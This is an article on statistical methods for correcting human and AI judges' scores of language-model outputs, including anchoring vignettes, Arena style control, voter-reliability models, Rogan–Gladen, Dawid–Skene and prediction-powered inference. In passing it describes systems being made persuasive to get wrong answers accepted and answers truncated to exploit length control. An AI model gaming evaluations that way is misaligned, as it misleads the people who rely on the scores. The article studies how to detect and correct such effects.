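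An ideal rating is only an estimate of the judges' consensus. In the analysis of three questions, judge 36 seemed almost perfectly consistent, with a variability of 0.05. When Patz and colleagues included all 11 questions and the scores from other groups of judges, the figure rose to 0.37, probably because judge 36 disagreed with some of the added judges. If most judges give high ratings to answers that are confidently wrong, the ideal ratings for those answers will also be high.

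### Fixed examples that every judge scores

Survey researchers have a harder version of this problem. When people rate their own health or political influence, no two respondents rate the same person. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) solved this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people that every respondent rates on the same scale.

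King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, whose country had recently voted out its ruling party in a free election. Everyone then rated how much say five invented people had, all of whom lacked clean drinking water. One of them, Alison, supported an opposition candidate who was likely to win, while another, Moses, couldn't vote and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents gave themselves less say than they gave Moses. When King and colleagues compared each person's own rating with the ratings that person gave the invented people, the order of the two countries reversed.

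The same method could correct scores for model outputs. Each judge would score the same few answers, such as a weak, a middling and a good one, along with the outputs being evaluated.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak example | 3 | 1 |
| Middling example | 5 | 3 |
| Good example | 7 | 5 |
| New output | 5 | 4 |
| Position of the new output | Equal to the middling example | Between the middling and good examples |
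| Corrected score | 4 | 5 |

The corrected score is the output's position relative to the three examples. An output below the weak example gets a 1, one equal to it gets a 2, one between the weak and middling examples gets a 3, and so on up to 7 for an output above the good example. Judge A's output has the higher raw score but the lower corrected score.

This simple version needs no statistical model and makes no assumption about the spacing of a judge's scores, so it also corrects for centrality. But it loses information. If a judge gives the weak example, the middling example and a new output the same score, the output's position could be anything from 2 to 4. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* describes methods for choosing vignettes that provide more information.

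The method assumes that judges use the scale in the same way for the examples as for everything else. Judges who recognize the examples as a test may score them more carefully, so organizers should mix them in without marking them. The method also assumes that all judges see the same level of quality in each example, apart from random error. This is difficult to achieve even in health surveys, according to *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*.

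It isn't clear that anyone has yet used anchoring vignettes to correct scores for model outputs. Exam boards similarly give judges papers that experts have already scored, but mainly to monitor the judges. Vignettes should add proportionally less work here than in surveys, where each person gives only one or a few ratings of themselves. Five fixed examples add only 5% to the work of a judge who scores 100 outputs. They also give all the judges some outputs in common, providing the overlap that the many-facet model needs.

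Researchers have to choose the examples with the evaluation in mind. If the middling example is long and confident but contains a mistake, judges who miss the mistake will rate it higher than judges who catch it, and the method will treat this as a difference in leniency. If every judge misses the mistake, comparing their scores with the example won't reveal that they missed it.

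## Correcting pairwise votes for style and for differences between voters

A judge's severity distorts scores on rating scales but has little effect on pairwise votes, because a strict judge can pick the better of two answers as well as a lenient one can. Votes can still depend on which answer was on the left, how long each answer was, and whether the voter read either of them. Researchers correct for these influences by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model.

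### Strength minus strength

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength β. The logit of the chance p that system A beats system B is the difference between their strengths:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β_A − β_B

The Bradley-Terry model is the Rasch model with a second system in place of the judge's severity. If system A wins 60% of its votes against system B, A is stronger by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 logits. Leaderboards multiply this difference by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to convert it to the Elo scale, which gives A a lead of about 70 points.

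Because differences in strength add up, the model also predicts results for pairs that never met. If B leads C by 0.41 too, A leads C by about 0.81 and should win 69% of the votes. These predictions can fail when systems are good at different things, since A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. A system's score then depends on which opponents it met most often. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena gives frequent pairings less weight, under a scheme it improved in July 2025.

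The basic model has no place for ties. A common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side. If A wins 50% of the votes, B wins 30% and 20% are ties, A's share is 60%. Dropping the ties would raise it to 62.5% by ignoring the voters who saw no difference. Half-wins also lose information, because on a site with separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad", two excellent answers and two useless ones have the same effect on the scores.

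### Position and conversation history

To correct for the order of presentation, we add a term α for the advantage of being on the left. With A on the left,

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β_A − β_B + α

With A on the right, α has a minus sign. Suppose A wins 65% of votes when it is on the left and 55% when it is on the right. The logits of these win rates are 0.62 and 0.20. Their average, 0.41, is A's lead in strength, and half the gap between them, 0.21, is α, the advantage of the left side. Between two equally good systems, the one on the left would win 55% of the time.

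Random placement prevents this advantage from consistently helping one system, but it doesn't correct for the effects of an ongoing conversation. In 2025, the site began letting visitors continue after a vote, and it passed the winning answer to the next two systems as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that Google's Gemini models scored lower when these later votes counted, but did better when the previous winner was also a Gemini model.

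A similar problem appeared in 2026, when the site started turning some ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Arena found that these votes favored the answer on the left and systems from the organization whose model had given the earlier answers. It added a term for each bias in May 2026.

### Subtracting length and formatting

Style terms work in the same way:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β_A − β_B + α + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in formatting)

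Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, its answers are usually 1.2 units longer, and γ₁ is 0.25 per unit. Length then accounts for 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.30 of A's log-odds lead of 0.41. The adjusted lead is 0.11, which equals a win rate of about 53%, or a lead of 19 Elo points instead of 71.

The estimate of γ₁ comes mainly from differences between prompts. If A does better against B on the prompts where its answer is unusually long, the regression attributes the improvement to length. A's being wordier than B on average can't determine γ₁, because a higher β_A would explain A's wins equally well.

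| How much longer A's answer is | Logit | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0.11 | 53% |
| 1 unit | 0.36 | 59% |
| 2 units | 0.61 | 65% |

The first row gives the adjusted win rate, which is an extrapolation if A and B rarely write answers of the same length.

### Style control in August 2024

Chatbot Arena introduced this correction after users asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. *Does style matter?*, a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, describes terms for an answer's length and for how many headers, lists and bold passages it contains. For each feature, the researchers divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, so 40 words against 20 counts as a much larger gap than 520 against 500. They then rescaled the results to make the coefficients comparable.

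| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one has a 56% chance of winning. That advantage is worth about 43 Elo points, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when length was added to the regression. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the higher coefficient had included some of the effect of length.

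The table shows how ranks changed. Systems share a rank if the votes can't separate them.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, none → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
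| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

The post says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed at sixth with both controls, and it gained only one place on hard prompts. In the overall ranking, Grok-2-mini fell at least nine places with every version of the controls, while GPT-4o-mini fell two places with the control for length alone and five with each of the others. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the control for length and eight from the control for formatting, so its corrected rank depended heavily on which features the researchers controlled for.

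### How Arena treats style now

Style control is still part of the rankings. Arena says it chose the Bradley–Terry model partly because it is easy to extend with style terms. In August 2025, the company switched its leaderboard for web-search models back to the model without style terms because style had different effects there, which implies that it was adjusting at least some other leaderboards for style by default. The effects of style in ordinary chat seem fairly stable, since Arena found little change in the style coefficients in data from April to July 2025.

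In 2025, Arena also tested adding emojis and tone to the features it corrects for, using a language model to classify tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask to be insulted. With these features added, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena said it would extend the correction to every category, but the voting data it released that July listed only length and formatting counts for style control, so it is unclear whether the correction for tone became part of the standard ranking.

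Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on comparisons that appear while people chat with a model of their choice. Its regression corrects for loading time, as well as position, length, formatting and whether a system was already part of the conversation. Answers that took longer to load won more votes. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer.

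### The same correction for a machine judge

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline system's answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a regression to these comparisons, with terms for the system, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to predict what the win rate would be if the system's answers were as long as the baseline's. The length term levels off, so each extra word has less effect as the difference in length grows.

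To test the correction, they told the same systems to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, rounded to whole percentages.

| System | Uncorrected | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 / 50 / 64 | 42 / 50 / 52 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14 / 18 / 25 | 23 / 24 / 23 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9 / 16 / 24 | 18 / 25 / 30 |

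The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but for Claude 2.1 it reduced the range only from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining difference may be real, since an instruction to be brief can make a system leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that one system's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

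The corrected ranking of 38 systems correlated at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's, up from 0.94 before the correction (p = 0.07). This is decent evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was more biased towards length than people were. It can't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias, because Chatbot Arena's own votes weren't yet corrected for style, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that its voters probably have biases too.

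### When longer answers deserve to win

Both corrections assume that votes would change by γ₁ if length alone changed. But a system may write longer answers to prompts for which it has more relevant information, and the regression then removes credit for useful detail too.

The opposite error comes from unmeasured traits. Suppose voters also reward A for sounding more confident than B. If confidence is unrelated to length or formatting, its whole effect is counted in A's estimated strength. If confident answers also tend to be long, the length coefficient absorbs some of the effect, just as the list coefficient had absorbed the effect of length.

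Both errors can occur at once. Suppose A's lead of 0.41 over B has these (invented) parts:

| Source of A's lead | Logit | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Better content, unrelated to length | 0.05 | Yes |
| Useful detail that makes answers longer | 0.20 | Yes |
| Wordiness | 0.10 | No |
| Confident tone | 0.06 | No |

A fair lead would be 0.25, or a win rate of 56%. The raw votes give 60%, which is four points too high, and the style-controlled votes give 53%, which is three points too low. With different numbers, the correction could reduce the error much more or increase it.

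Loading time shows the same difficulty with real systems. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh with extended thinking switched on, and from second to fourth without it. Extended thinking makes a system slower and may also make its answers better, so a control for slowness can remove the benefit of the thinking. (With length and formatting in the regression as well, the thinking version came third.)

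Dubois and colleagues also show how someone could exploit the assumption. They cut nearly all of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. Bad answers were then always short, so the regression attributed the losses to shortness. The win rate was 3.7% before length control and 25.9% after it. Limiting the size of the length coefficient lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

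### Changing the style at random

A leaderboard picks the systems at random but not the style of their answers, which is why LMSYS called its analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials. Formatting would be the easiest feature to test. For each comparison, the site could randomly show A's answer either with its headers and bold type or as plain text with the same words. On average, the two groups of answers would then be equally accurate, detailed and confident, and would also match on features nobody has thought to measure. Any systematic difference in A's win rate would therefore come from the formatting. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 votes per version, assuming independent votes, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

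Length is harder to randomize because removing words usually removes information. Editors could prepare one version with the same facts in fewer words and another with fewer facts. In the invented example above, voters would choose A's original answers 60% of the time, the condensed ones 58% and the ones without the useful detail 53%. The regression can't separate these two drops, but the experiment would show that most of the advantage of length came from content. A's confident tone would still inflate all three figures unless it were randomized too.

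### Voters who choose at random

The plain Bradley–Terry model treats every voter alike. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced, also estimates how reliable each voter is. If q is the Bradley–Terry chance that A beats B, a voter with reliability η chooses A with probability

p = η × q + (1 − η) × (1 − q)

A voter with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and one with η = 0 reverses its probabilities. With η = 0.5, p is 50% regardless of the systems' strengths, so the vote provides no information about them.

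In the simplest case, one system is so much better that a perfectly reliable voter would always choose it. A vote for A then multiplies the odds that A is the better system by η/(1 − η), where η is the probability that the voter chooses the better system.

| Reliability η | One vote for A multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 1 (no effect) |
| 0.25 | 1/3 (counts against A) |

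Nobody knows the voters' reliabilities in advance, so the program estimates them together with the systems' strengths. In effect, it ranks the systems, checks how often each voter agrees with the ranking, adjusts the weights and ranks the systems again, repeating until the results stop changing. The estimates become unstable when there are few votes per system. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes the original remedy, which adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item. This keeps the scores from getting too far apart.

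Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, applied a similar idea to Chatbot Arena. Their model multiplies the difference in strength by an ability θ for each voter:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = θ × (β_A − β_B)

This θ resembles the discrimination that Wu estimated for essay judges. A voter who chooses at random has a θ of about zero, and one who prefers the weaker systems has a negative θ. Estimating θ improved predictions of votes from spring 2023 only slightly, from 0.749 to 0.758 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

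In simulations, Liu and colleagues altered the votes of up to half the voters. Their method cut the resulting inconsistency in the rankings to about 30% of what the standard methods produced, and it identified roughly nine in ten of the altered voters. However, in the "random" condition they changed every win for A into either a tie or a win for B, so those voters were systematically wrong. A voter who really tossed a coin would keep about half of the original choices and be harder to identify.

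Voters who choose at random do limited damage to a ranking. If they see the same mix of pairs as everyone else, their votes shrink all the gaps between systems without favoring any of them. Weighting votes by each voter's reliability matters more when votes are scarce or when people deliberately vote for a particular system.

The main practical obstacle is that most voters vote too rarely. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than 50 votes, which left 42 voters and 4,321 of the original 33,000 comparisons. On Scale AI's leaderboard, people with fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of the total. Five votes are weak evidence of a voter's reliability, because someone who chose by coin toss would have a 19% chance of agreeing with the majority at least four times.

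### Voters who know more than the majority

Crowd-BT and am-ELO both measure how well a voter agrees with a ranking that the other voters largely determine, since neither method has access to the right answers. In am-ELO, reversing the ranking and changing the sign of every voter's ability, θ, fits the votes equally well. When Liu and colleagues ran the program five times without a rule to prevent this, two runs gave one order and three gave the opposite. Their rule makes the abilities add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most people vote responsibly.

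This assumption can penalize expertise. Suppose that in half of all comparisons one system is better in every way, and in the other half one system is more polished and the other is more accurate. Most voters prefer polish, so the more polished systems rank higher. The figures below are invented.

| Votes that match the ranking | Ordinary voter | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| One system better in every way | 75% | 90% |
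| Polished against accurate | 75% | 20% |
| All comparisons | 75% | 55% |

Crowd-BT would give the experts a reliability of about 0.55, close to the 0.5 of someone voting at random. By the odds in the earlier table, five expert votes would not outweigh one ordinary vote. The experts are better at the easy comparisons and notice errors in the hard ones, yet their votes would get almost no weight. If they disagreed with the majority a little more often, Crowd-BT would count each of their votes as evidence for the answer they rejected.

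Newer methods, such as the one in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), still estimate each voter's quality, and any method that does so from agreement alone has this weakness. The same weakness may affect filters for suspicious votes. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", meaning people whose votes seem arbitrary. Its announcement doesn't explain how the filter distinguishes an arbitrary voter from one with unusual knowledge or taste.

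Organizers can avoid the problem by estimating each voter's reliability from how often they catch planted errors, as in the screening tests described earlier. A voter who catches the errors then keeps a high weight, even if they often disagree with other voters on the remaining pairs. For matters of taste, it is safer to remove only voters who fail simple attention checks and to publish separate rankings for groups with different preferences.

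## Correcting for judges' error rates and for who the judges are

The Rasch and Bradley–Terry models score outputs or systems only relative to one another, so even when adjusted for strict judges or long answers, they don't give the share of a system's answers that are right. Researchers can estimate that share from yes-or-no verdicts, such as "this answer is accurate", if they know how often the judges are wrong.

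### From accepted answers to right answers

Medical screening has the same problem, because an imperfect test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). For model outputs, let A be the share of right answers that judges accept and R the share of wrong answers that they reject. (In the earlier notation for checkers, R is H and A is 1 − F.) Judges accept most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones, so

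observed share = true share × A + (1 − true share) × (1 − R)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + R − 1) / (A + R − 1)

Suppose judges accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If they accept 80% of a system's answers, the true share of right answers is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 75%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when the judges are language models.

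Now suppose the developer makes the system more persuasive without making it more accurate, so that judges reject only 30% of its wrong answers. The observed share rises to 85% while the true share stays at 75%. Organizers who measure R again will get 75% after the correction. Those who reuse the old R of 50% will get 0.35/0.4, or 87.5%, and report a gain of 12.5 points. They would have been closer without the correction, because the raw verdicts show a gain of only 5 points.

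Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with an answer key, and used other language models as judges. The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 4.8 | – |
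| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |

Correcting with shared error rates nearly tripled a lead that already favored the wrong model. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so A + R − 1 was only about 0.09 for Gemma, against 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies every error in the estimates. When A + R is exactly 1, judges accept right and wrong answers equally often, and their verdicts contain no information about the true share.

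The formula can also give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to AI systems that recommend items from a catalog. For one dataset of films, an error rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were negative.

Planted errors are a convenient way to estimate R, and the untouched originals are a convenient way to estimate A. The test items can contain a different proportion of wrong answers from the real ones. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied that proportion, the average bias of the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed below 0.7 points. However, the planted errors need to be as hard to catch as the system's own. If judges reject 70% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, the corrected share in the first example is 83%, which is further from the truth than the raw 80%.

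### Error rates without an answer key

Sometimes nobody has any reference labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each judge's error rates from the verdicts alone. Their data, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, analyze again, came from anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before surgery. The method works like this:

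1. Take the majority verdict on each item as its provisional true label.
2. Compare each judge with these labels to estimate how often that judge makes each kind of mistake.
3. With those error rates and the overall share of positive items, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each item is positive.
4. Estimate the error rates again, counting each item in proportion to its probability, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

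In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) applied this approach to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers independently looked for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The last column below is calculated from the error rates Walter and Irwig estimated.

| Readers who saw thickening | Men | Majority verdict | Probability of thickening |
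|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 34 | Yes | Over 99% |
| 1 and 3 | 19 | Yes | 99% |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | Yes | 95% |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | Yes | 95% |
| 1 only | 23 | No | 27% |
| 3 only | 21 | No | 27% |
| 2 only | 59 | No | 6% |
| None | 1,513 | No | 0.1% |

Readers 1 and 3 each missed about a quarter of the cases and raised false alarms for about 1% of healthy men. Reader 2 missed 36% and raised false alarms for 3.5%. A lone "yes" from reader 2 is therefore weak evidence, while one from reader 1 or 3 is worth a second look, but a majority vote discards it in either case.

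The method can also overrule a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three judges choose the same label, but that label has only an 11% chance of being correct. This is because it is the rarer of the two possible labels and the judges who chose it are less accurate than the third.

Estimating judges' error rates from their verdicts alone requires at least three judges. With two, there are five unknowns (two error rates per judge and the share of positive items), but the table of verdicts gives only three independent numbers. With three, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, which leaves none for testing whether the statistical model is right. A fourth judge leaves six spare numbers for such a test, although Walter and Irwig warn that the test may have little power.

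### When judges share an error

The calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently of one another, both on answers that are right and on answers that are wrong. Walter and Irwig acknowledge that their results could mean either that reader 2 is less accurate than the others, or that readers 1 and 3 tend to make the same mistakes and so look more accurate than they are.

In an invented case where this fails badly, three judges check 200 answers, 100 of which are right. Judge 3, an expert, makes no mistakes. Judges 1 and 2 catch the clumsy wrong answers but both accept the 40 that are fluent and confident.

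| Judges 1 and 2 | Judge 3 | Answers | Truth | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 100 | Right | Right |
| Accept | Reject | 40 | Wrong | Right |
| Reject | Reject | 60 | Wrong | Wrong |

Judges 1 and 2 always agree. The method assumes that judges make mistakes independently, in which case these two would sometimes have accepted different wrong answers, so it estimates that neither fooled judge made any mistakes. It also estimates that 70% of the answers are right, instead of 50%, and that the expert rejects 29% of right answers. Torrance (1994) described the same pattern in medical tests, where estimated error rates are too low for observers who depend on one another and too high for any independent observer in the group.

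If the expert had been fooled too, the judges would not have disagreed about anything. No method that relies only on the judges' own verdicts can detect a bias that all of them share. In the formula for a judge's score given at the beginning, if the quality of an answer is one point lower and the shared bias on it is one point higher, every judge's score stays the same, and so do the differences between judges. Nobody can tell from those scores which combination of quality and bias is the true one, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for panels of AI judges.

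As with the majority votes described earlier, a larger panel does little to remove bias when the judges' biases are correlated. In an example from *Decision System Engineering* (2026), twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

Reference labels can expose a shared error because they bring in information from outside the panel. In the invented case, an organizer could take a random 20 of the 140 answers that judges 1 and 2 accepted, have them checked against sources, and expect to find about six wrong ones. The labels have to be independent, because the error stays hidden if the people who set them fall for the same fluent answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the AI judge's verdict on the labeling form and acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards that verdict. Organizers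 should hide the ordinary judges' verdicts from whoever sets the reference labels.

One partial exception uses logic in place of labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave language models pairs of claims such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges both accept both claims, they must share a mistake, even if we don't know which claim is false. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions of this kind could prove that at least 11% were false. The check misses judges who accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of judges who are right. Human judges would also need to see the two claims separately, because most would notice the contradiction if they saw them together.

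### Many cheap verdicts and a few reference labels

Reference labels cost too much to collect for every answer. Prediction-powered inference combines a small random sample of them with a large number of cheap verdicts:

estimate = share accepted overall − (share accepted − share right, in the labeled sample)

Suppose judges accept 80% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 100 of those answers, they accept 77, but the reference labels show that only 72 are right. The judges were too generous by 5 points in the sample, so subtracting 5 from 80 gives an estimate that 75% of all the answers are right. Organizers don't need to know A or R, and a bias that all the judges share doesn't skew the estimate, because the sample measures its average effect directly.

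The same estimate equals 72 + (80 − 77). The judges accepted fewer answers in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample was a little worse than average, so the labeled share moves up by 3 points. That difference is less informative when the judges are weak, so a tuned version called PPI++ multiplies it by a weight that shrinks towards zero as the judges get closer to guessing. For judges with an A of 90% and an R of 50%, the best weight is about 0.47, and the estimate becomes 73.4%.

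*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with Rogan–Gladen. It proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference is always more precise unless the judges are perfect, and that for yes-or-no verdicts no standard method is more precise than the tuned version. The next table uses the paper's formulas to show standard errors, in percentage points, for three kinds of judge. The system being evaluated is right 75% of the time, and there are 100 reference labels and enough judge verdicts that they add no random error.

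| Judges | Reference labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 95%, R = 90% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| A = 90%, R = 50% | 4.3 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| A = 90%, R = 30% | 4.3 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

With good judges, all three methods give much better estimates than the reference labels alone. With the judges from the first example, Rogan–Gladen is twice as imprecise as ignoring the judges' verdicts and averaging the 100 labels, and even the tuned method helps only as much as 23 more labels would. For the persuasive model in the last row, thousands of verdicts help about as much as six more labels would.

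Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They treated the human votes as the truth, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as AI judges, and let the methods use only a random tenth of the human votes. Over 1,000 such draws, intervals from the raw AI verdicts never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and rival. The tuned method's 90% intervals contained it about 90% of the time and averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

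That is clearly better than Rogan–Gladen, but a smaller improvement over using the known votes alone. By the ordinary formula, those 41 to 49 votes would have given an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. These AI judges were too weak to add much. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8.

Rogan–Gladen's one remaining advantage over prediction-powered inference is that it doesn't need a new random sample of answers from each system tested. It can use planted errors, or labels from any mix of right and wrong answers, as long as A and R are the same for the system being tested.

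These studies all used language models as the cheap judges. The formulas work equally well for crowd workers, but three things change in practice.

A crowd's error rates are averages over careful and careless judges, so the labeled answers should be a random sample of all the judges' work. Verdicts from the same judge are also not independent of each other, so researchers who calculate a confidence interval by resampling should resample whole judges as well as answers.

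Second, human verdicts cost money. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a reference label cost about 16 times as much as a cheap score. For the three kinds of judge in the table, the formulas imply that buying cheap verdicts is worthwhile only if a reference label costs more than about 3, 19 and 66 times as much as one verdict, respectively. At that paper's ratio of 16, organizers with judges of the second kind should spend the whole budget on reference labels.

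The third change is in what counts as the truth. An ordinary human vote can serve as the reference label for correcting AI judges, but correcting human judges requires a better reference, such as the verdict of a trained fact-checker with sources and enough time. For a question like "which answer do you prefer?", a voter's preference can be careless or unstable, but there is no answer key to correct it with, so it matters whose preferences the organizers have collected.

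### Weighting votes to a population

Suppose 1,000 people compare models X and Y. Of the 800 voters under 35, 60% prefer X, and of the 200 older voters, 45% do. X wins 57% of all votes. But if only 30% of the adults the organizers care about are under 35, the result mostly reflects a minority. Post-stratification weights each group by its share of the population:

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 45% = 49.5%

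X no longer has a clear lead. The estimate is also less precise, because 200 people now account for 70% of it. The standard error rises from 1.6 points to 2.5, as if only about 400 people had voted.

Small groups make this worse, and groups quickly become small when organizers divide voters by age, ethnicity and politics at once. If only 20 older people had voted and six of them had preferred X, simple weighting would put X at 39%, and that estimate would depend largely on those 20 votes. Multilevel post-stratification first moves each group's figure towards the value predicted from the other groups, and it moves the figures for small groups further.

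In the two-group case, suppose organizers know from earlier comparisons that the gap between the age groups varies around zero with a standard deviation of 7 points. The sampling error from 20 votes is 11.2 points. The older group's own figure then gets a weight of 7²/(7² + 11.2²), or 0.28, and the younger group's figure gets the rest. (This ignores the small sampling error in the younger group.)

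| Older voters | Prefer X | X overall, simple weighting | Older group after pooling | X overall, multilevel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45% | 49.5% | 48% | 52% |
| 20 | 30% | 39% | 52% | 54% |

The estimate for older people depends mostly on their own votes when 200 of them have voted, but heavily on younger people's votes when only 20 have. This is reasonable if the two groups usually agree, but if older people really do dislike X, the estimate won't show it until more of them vote.

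Prolific runs a leaderboard of this kind called HUMAINE. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe how 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chatted with two unnamed models side by side, sending each message to both. After at least three turns, participants picked the better model overall and on four qualities, or declared a tie. By early 2026 the leaderboard had grown from 28 models to 33 and held 174,000 votes, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026).

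The analysis uses a multilevel Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system an overall strength plus adjustments for the voter's age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. The researchers average the adjustments using census shares, though neither country's census records party affiliation, so the political weights presumably come from elsewhere. Estimating three separate adjustments takes far fewer votes than estimating every combination of age, ethnicity and politics. But the model can't represent a preference specific to one combination, such as a dislike of one system among older Republicans that older people and Republicans in general don't share.

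Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Voters' preferences varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it dropped from second to tenth between the same age groups.

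Some of this movement must be noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied. But noise doesn't easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as the other two. The age gap may also partly reflect what people asked about, rather than only their taste. Participants chose their own topics, so if older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, each group judged the models on different questions.

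### Volunteers and the people who never volunteer

Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who took part resemble those who didn't. A 70-year-old who signs up for Prolific probably uses computers more than most 70-year-olds, and giving that person's vote more weight doesn't make it more typical.

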